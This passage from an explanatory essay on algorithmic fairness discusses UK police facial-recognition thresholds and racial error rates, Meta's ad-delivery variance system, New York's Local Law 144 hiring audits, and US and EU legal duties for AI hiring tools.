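Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why any proxy represents the real goal. This advice fits the case because the unfairness came from using a cost forecast to decide who needed help. A hospital could have used the same predictions to forecast next year's budget without depriving anyone of care. But the product was sold for deciding who needed help, and hospitals could not retrain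 it, so the developer was still the obvious party to change what the model predicted.

### Where to set the threshold

British police changed the effect of a facial recognition model without altering the model. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each comparison a similarity score and returns only the photographs that score above a threshold as possible matches.

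Raising the threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the database but return fewer photographs of the wrong people. The National Physical Laboratory measured both errors in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) for the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. In the table, "found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person, and "false" is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody.

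| Threshold | Found: Asian | Found: Black | Found: white | False: Asian | False: Black | False: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

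The choice of threshold affects both how many errors the software makes and which kind of error is unequal between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, there are no false matches, but the software misses 13% of Black volunteers and only 2% of Asian volunteers. At 0.80, it finds nearly everyone, but almost all the false matches fall on Black and Asian people. The widest gap in false match rates at 0.80 is between Black women, at 9.9%, and white men, at 0%.

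The two errors also harm different people. A miss deprives the police of a lead and may leave a victim without an answer. A false match can turn an innocent person in the database into a suspect. Anyone who cares most about the second harm would choose a high threshold, and 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these figures. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. Blurred pictures from a security camera would probably get lower scores even when the match is correct, so a high threshold would miss more people in real investigations.

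Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the test report came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Its documents recorded that this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but also cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

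Of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing a possible match, but some of those 42 would have produced only the wrong people, so the drop does not show how much the police lost. To judge the reversal, the council would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct, and the documents Wilding and Boffey quote give only the total.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold they now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests suggests that it may be about 0.80 or below. The *Summary* reports that, at the police setting, the software succeeds over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the overall success rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the racial gaps in false matches are large. The *Summary* describes these gaps as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

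Police also choose whose pictures to search for, and the laboratory found that this choice can matter more than the bias in the algorithm. A false match is usually someone from the same group as the person in the picture. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the testers adjusted the mix of searches to resemble police arrests, the figure fell to 9%. That was still far above Black women's share of the arrests used in the adjustment, which was about 1%. White men accounted for 69% of those arrests and 29% of the false matches.

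Cameras that scan passers-by in real time use different software, and similarity scores from different products are not comparable. For the live software, the laboratory had found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. London's Metropolitan Police used that setting in 2024–25, when 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. This is a good record on false alerts, though it doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The laboratory now recommends 0.64, but forces may set a lower threshold, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. If they did, the test results would no longer describe how the cameras perform in use.

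### What officers do with a match

The Home Office defends the custody-photograph system mainly by saying that police never act on a match alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator checks them again, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory deliberately left these checks out of its test, so its false-match rates are higher than the rate at which the software would lead police to the wrong person if the checks worked.

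The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined the checks and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to confirm matches before acting on them. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

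Staff have to make these checks often. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Someone therefore had to rule faces in or out in about 216,000 searches. Under the stricter threshold that the forces rejected, the figure would have been about 41,000 if the 14% rate had held. By undoing the change, the council moved much of the job of preventing false suspicion from the software to the staff.

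By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, which makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. The association of police commissioners, APCC (2025), attributed the absence of known harm more to "luck" than to design.

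### What to monitor

An organisation that monitors its system still has to choose what to count. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a US Department of Justice discrimination case by agreeing to measure and reduce demographic skew in its housing advertisements. The results depended heavily on what was counted under the agreement.

Whenever Meta has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

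total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the person will act on the advertisement + quality score

Meta's software estimates how likely a person is to respond to an advertisement and rates the advertisement's quality. It normally sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget. This serves the business aim of showing people advertisements they are likely to click on, but it can also skew the audience even when the advertiser has excluded nobody. If the software predicts that men will click on an advertisement for warehouse work more often than women will, it will tend to show the advertisement to men.

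To meet the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all advertisements Meta has recently shown to people the advertiser could reach. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta has shown this advertisement.

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. When the software detects a gap like this, it raises or lowers the bid for particular kinds of user. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the part of the software that adjusts bids does not receive individual users' sex or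 estimated race. The settlement required a variance of 10% or less by race for 81% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and by sex for 91.7% of them.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things like golf, hair products and university courses, spending $20 on each. They switched the system on for one advertisement in each pair by labelling it as a housing advertisement. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, usually below 5%.

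The size of this improvement is a little uncertain because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that had the system switched on, which made those advertisements likely to come out close to the target. But the system also produced similar audiences for advertisements that normally attract quite different people, which is good evidence that it works.

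With the system on, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The researchers also compared how many people in each group saw the advertisement for the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, it reached fewer people in both groups. Researchers call this "levelling down", meaning that a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. If the advertisement were for a flat or a job, fewer people in every group would hear about it.

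The settlement allowed this because it set no minimum for the number of people reached. It also counted showings rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. And it counted every advertisement equally, however large its audience. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore in principle meet the racial target without changing most of what people saw, though the researchers had no evidence that it did so.

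An outside reviewer, paid by Meta, checked compliance by recalculating the variance from summary figures that Meta supplied. The reviewer ran no test advertisements and received no data on costs, so it could confirm that Meta had met its targets without learning that advertisements were reaching fewer people.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it had no legal target to meet. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. The test used only one advertisement, repeated three times, but it suggests that Meta applied the same safeguard more loosely where nobody required a result. The system did not cover education, and an earlier audit, *Auditing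 for Racial Discrimination* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), found racial skew in how Meta delivered advertisements for real schools.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements. France's Defender of Rights came to a similar conclusion that October, calling it indirect discrimination. Both equality bodies relied on test advertisements from the campaign group Global Witness, which had not targeted them at either sex. Neither body can force Meta to comply. The rulings concerned who actually saw the advertisements, which was also measured under the American settlement, but they did not test the American system.

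### When to stop

Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot when it could no longer rule out discrimination. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO audited the force afterwards and was still working with it on the risks.

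The police kept using the custody-photograph system. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups, and in the meantime the police have reissued their guidance and training. Stopping would have been more disruptive than it was in Amsterdam, where caseworkers could go back to choosing cases themselves. Forces across the country run about 25,000 searches a month, and no officer can look through 19 million photographs. But the police could have kept using the system with the stricter threshold, which they had already tried.

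Outsiders can press an organisation to pause only if they know there is a problem. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had been told more than a year earlier. The Home Office may itself lack information about live cameras, as PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* reports that the ministry does not track how forces use them.

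### Why organisations choose as they do

The police openly explained that the stricter setting made a useful tool much less useful. The forces benefited from the lower threshold, while its drawbacks fell on people in the database who would rarely learn that they had come up in a search. The drawbacks of Meta's system also fell on others, since advertisers paid more and users saw fewer opportunities.

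Studies of people who build AI products describe similar pressures. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Teams often learned about unfairness from complaints or press coverage, and many lacked the data on users' groups needed to find it earlier. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners at three technology companies. These practitioners had trouble deciding which groups to test for, and said that business priorities put paying customers ahead of marginalised people. Both studies rely on what practitioners said, and mostly concern developers. An employer that buys its software probably has even less staff time and expertise for this work.

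A more recent study, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), applied a method from safety engineering to recruitment at an international machinery company and a public university. Analysts and staff map every step of the process, then look for points where unfairness could enter. They rate each one by how serious and how likely it is, and propose a change to the procedure. At the insurer, for example, they might notice that one recruiter alone decides which low-scoring applicants get a second look, and propose that a colleague review those decisions.

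In one of the two organisations, the analysts found hazards in 27% of the steps and other elements they had mapped. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed remedies were suitable, but warned that circumstances in their organisations might make them hard to carry out. Remedies such as independent review and group decisions require time from more people. The study recorded staff opinions of the analysis but did not measure whether hiring became fairer.

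### Discretion as a means of repair

Organisations that are free to undo a safeguard can also use that freedom to make up for a poor model. For about a month, the police chiefs reduced the bias of a flawed algorithm by changing a setting, although they could not rewrite the algorithm itself. Colorado's social workers seem to have made fairer decisions than their model would have produced alone. If organisations had to follow a developer's settings exactly, they would lose these ways of correcting a poor model.

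In another example, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Compared with Meta's system, this nearly always reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. It required no access to Meta's algorithm, though splitting the budget equally doesn't guarantee equal audiences. Most advertisers could not copy the method because they don't know the race of the people they are trying to reach, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. The experiment shows that Meta's design, rather than the goal of a balanced audience, caused the loss of reach.

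The police case is evidence that fair outcomes don't depend only on the model, since the algorithm stayed the same while its bias fell and then rose again. But the case also supports building fairer models. The chiefs had to choose between less bias and more leads because the software's false matches were so unequal at the settings they found useful. If the replacement does as well on real pictures as the Home Office says it did in tests, a force could have both, and would have much less reason to lobby for a more biased setting.

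## Do audits and legal duties close the gap?

An organisation that gains from a less fair setting may keep it unless outsiders can object. Laws can help them by requiring organisations to test their systems and publish the results, or by making organisations liable for discriminatory decisions. The main legal rules for hiring software apply at different points between the model and the job offer.

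| Rule | What it examines | Who must comply | Can an unequal result alone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A tool's results by sex and race, often pooled across employers | The employer or employment agency | No |
| US disparate-impact law | The results of a particular employer's practice | The employer, and possibly the vendor | Yes, unless the employer can justify the practice |
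| The EU's AI Act | How the developer builds the system and how the deployer uses it | Both | No |

### What New York requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that turns information about applicants into a score, ranking or recommendation. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules allow an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection method, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

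Local Law 144 requires the auditor to report impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that posted this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

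For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose the insurer scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. If the insurer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them come from group A, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

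Local Law 144 therefore covers the tool's output, but only part of its use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers who say the law doesn't apply

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the insurer's recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV, the insurer can decide that it needs no audit, even though a competitor using the same software might need one. The rules also exclude software that only transcribes interviews, so the speech model in the earlier example would not need its own audit,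 though the product that scores the transcripts might.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and call centres, where Narayanan thinks automated screening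 is most common.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits researchers found were below 0.8. The low number may reflect which audits employers chose to publish. In a companion study by Groves and co-authors, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

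Employers have a financial reason to keep their audits private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for such a case, so the incentive is strongest for employers with the worst results.

### What published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

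Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could change each group's selection rate:

lowest possible rate = number selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

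highest possible rate = (number selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

The city's worked example, described in the first section, shows how much this can matter. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, but it also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all. If, more realistically, 15% of them were Black, the same share as among the other applicants, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94, so the audit can't establish that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

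In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the more realistic one. These percentages show what the audits cannot rule out and do not estimate how many tools fail.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but readers often couldn't tell how many of them had applied to the employer that posted the report. An employer may rely on data pooled across employers if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool, and the rules set no minimum contribution. Audits of HireVue products posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington seemed to include some of the same results. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job, so readers usually couldn't check for gaps in individual positions, like those at pymetrics.

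Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which can test the auditor's arithmetic but not how the tool treats people.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, although applicants rarely have enough information to complain. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

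The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more staff, a new data analysis division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

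Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and fewer obvious errors, but it would not stop employers from arguing that their recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It also would not make auditors test the employer's actual cut-off.

### The four-fifths rule in court

New York took its impact ratio from the 1978 federal guidelines that introduced the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that federal agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for choosing which employers to investigate. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

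Showing a gap in selection rates is only the first step in a case, because the employer can then justify its practice. At that step, courts generally ask whether the gap is too large to be explained by chance, and some also ask whether it is big enough to matter in practice.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Suppose one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, and another hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. But if 1,000 Black applicants apply to each, hiring them at the same rate as white applicants would mean five more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

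### A legal test as a design target

In a lawsuit, the ratio describes what happened to real applicants. A developer that uses it as a target has to calculate it before anyone applies, on data the developer has chosen. Raghavan and Kim think this can lead developers to work on passing the test instead of finding out why a gap exists.

Suppose the vendor of the insurer's software tests it on 100 people from each of two groups. The software recommends 50 from group A and 35 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor then adds 50 well-qualified people from group B to the test data, and the software recommends 40 of them. Group B's rate is now 75 out of 150, the same as group A's, but the model has not changed and the insurer's applicants from group B will fare no better.

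A vendor can also choose a cut-off score at which both groups pass equally often, even while group A fills most of the top places. If recruiters work down the ranking and stop once they have enough candidates, the equal pass rates won't help group B.

Raghavan and Kim support continuing to compare selection rates, because these comparisons don't depend on records of who did well, such as managers' ratings, which may be biased. The comparisons can also push developers to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates.

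Raghavan and Kim want audits before launch to include three further tests: how well the scores predict the outcome, whether they predict it equally well for each group, and whether they are calibrated. Developers are well placed to run these tests because their training data include outcomes, such as how long each employee stayed. After launch, an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires, but it has data on real applicants, which the developer lacked. Each can therefore test something the other can't, which supports dividing duties between them. Raghavan and Kim also insist that a good audit result should not protect a company from a later discrimination claim, since that would reward companies for manipulating the audit. *Local Law 144* offers no such protection.

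### European duties for providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the division of duties described earlier. As adopted in 2024, it treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk. The developer (the "provider") must examine the training data for biases likely to cause discrimination, supply instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and give the people overseeing it the training and authority they need. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so it mainly regulates how organisations build and use a system rather than the decisions that result.

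Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, these deployers have to describe how they will use the system, identify the groups it may affect, assess the risks, and arrange ways to reduce harm and provide redress. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so the insurer probably wouldn't have to do this for its hiring software. The Act encourages deployers to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

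There is no evidence yet of how well these duties work, because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements while it completes standards and guidance. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the EU to use the delay to improve the assessments, for example by requiring that affected groups take part in them for important public uses.

### Suing the software company

American discrimination law has traditionally focused on employers, but one case could extend liability to their software vendors. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting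 applicants to its software. If that theory succeeds, a vendor could be directly liable for discrimination.

In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the decision let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

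The case also includes a collective claim of age discrimination covering about 15,000 people. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November 2026 to split it into individual suits, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. Splitting it could make the claims much harder to pursue, because a single rejected applicant can rarely afford to investigate a vendor's software and cannot show a pattern from one rejection. The court has yet to decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

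Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether companies that score applicants have duties under the federal law on consumer reports, best known for covering credit reports. That law gives people the right to see and dispute reports about them. If it applied to hiring scores, applicants could find errors without first proving discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a separate theory of liability.

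### Federal retreat and state laws

Federal policy on unequal outcomes has changed sharply. In April 2024 several agencies said in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws applied to automated systems. They warned that developers don't always understand or allow for the settings in which organisations will use their products. A year later, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Mills reports that federal officials went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

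Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and neither the order nor the memo repeals that law. They will probably get less help from federal investigators, and enforcement will depend more on private lawsuits and the states. The planned withdrawal of the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule would also have a limited effect in court, since the rule never bound judges.

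However, the federal retreat may weaken New York's law. Wright and colleagues explain that the law was supposed to work partly because published figures could lead to a federal investigation. With less risk of an investigation, an employer has less reason to hide a bad audit, but also less reason to replace the tool.

Some states are adding their own duties. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. The rule doesn't require anyone to test a model.

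### Are audits worth having?

New York's audits have been useful mainly as records. Because some employers had published their results, Gerchick and colleagues could compare tools and expose missing data, and the Comptroller could check the city's work. One employer withdrew an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but other researchers had already saved a copy. If the figures had no legal force, employers would have little reason to fear publishing them.

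Several of the law's weaknesses have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, that the agency publish them all in one place, and that old versions stay available. This would make it harder to hide a bad audit, though a city would still have to find employers that never commissioned one. Audits could also report results for each employer and position, using the employer's actual cut-off.

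Some companies also exaggerate what an audit shows. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools in several categories when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

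Ragnedda and Ruiu's more basic objection is that an audit that begins after an organisation has decided what to predict may give that decision authority without examining it. They call this "bias laundering", though they don't mean that auditors intend to hide discrimination. In New York's own example, the auditor of the "culture fit" tool compares how often each group scores well, but doesn't ask what culture fit means or whether it helps anyone do the job.

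The extra tests that Raghavan and Kim propose would solve only part of this problem, because they compare scores with whatever outcome the developer has chosen. Ragnedda and Ruiu consider existing audits necessary, and would have auditors also ask what would happen without the system, who controls it, who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can appeal a decision to someone with the power to change it.

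A disparate-impact case examines a tool's purpose to some extent, because the employer must show that its selection method is related to the job. But the case can begin only after the employer has rejected people and one of them suspects a pattern. A published audit of the employer's own decisions could give that person the evidence to bring a case.
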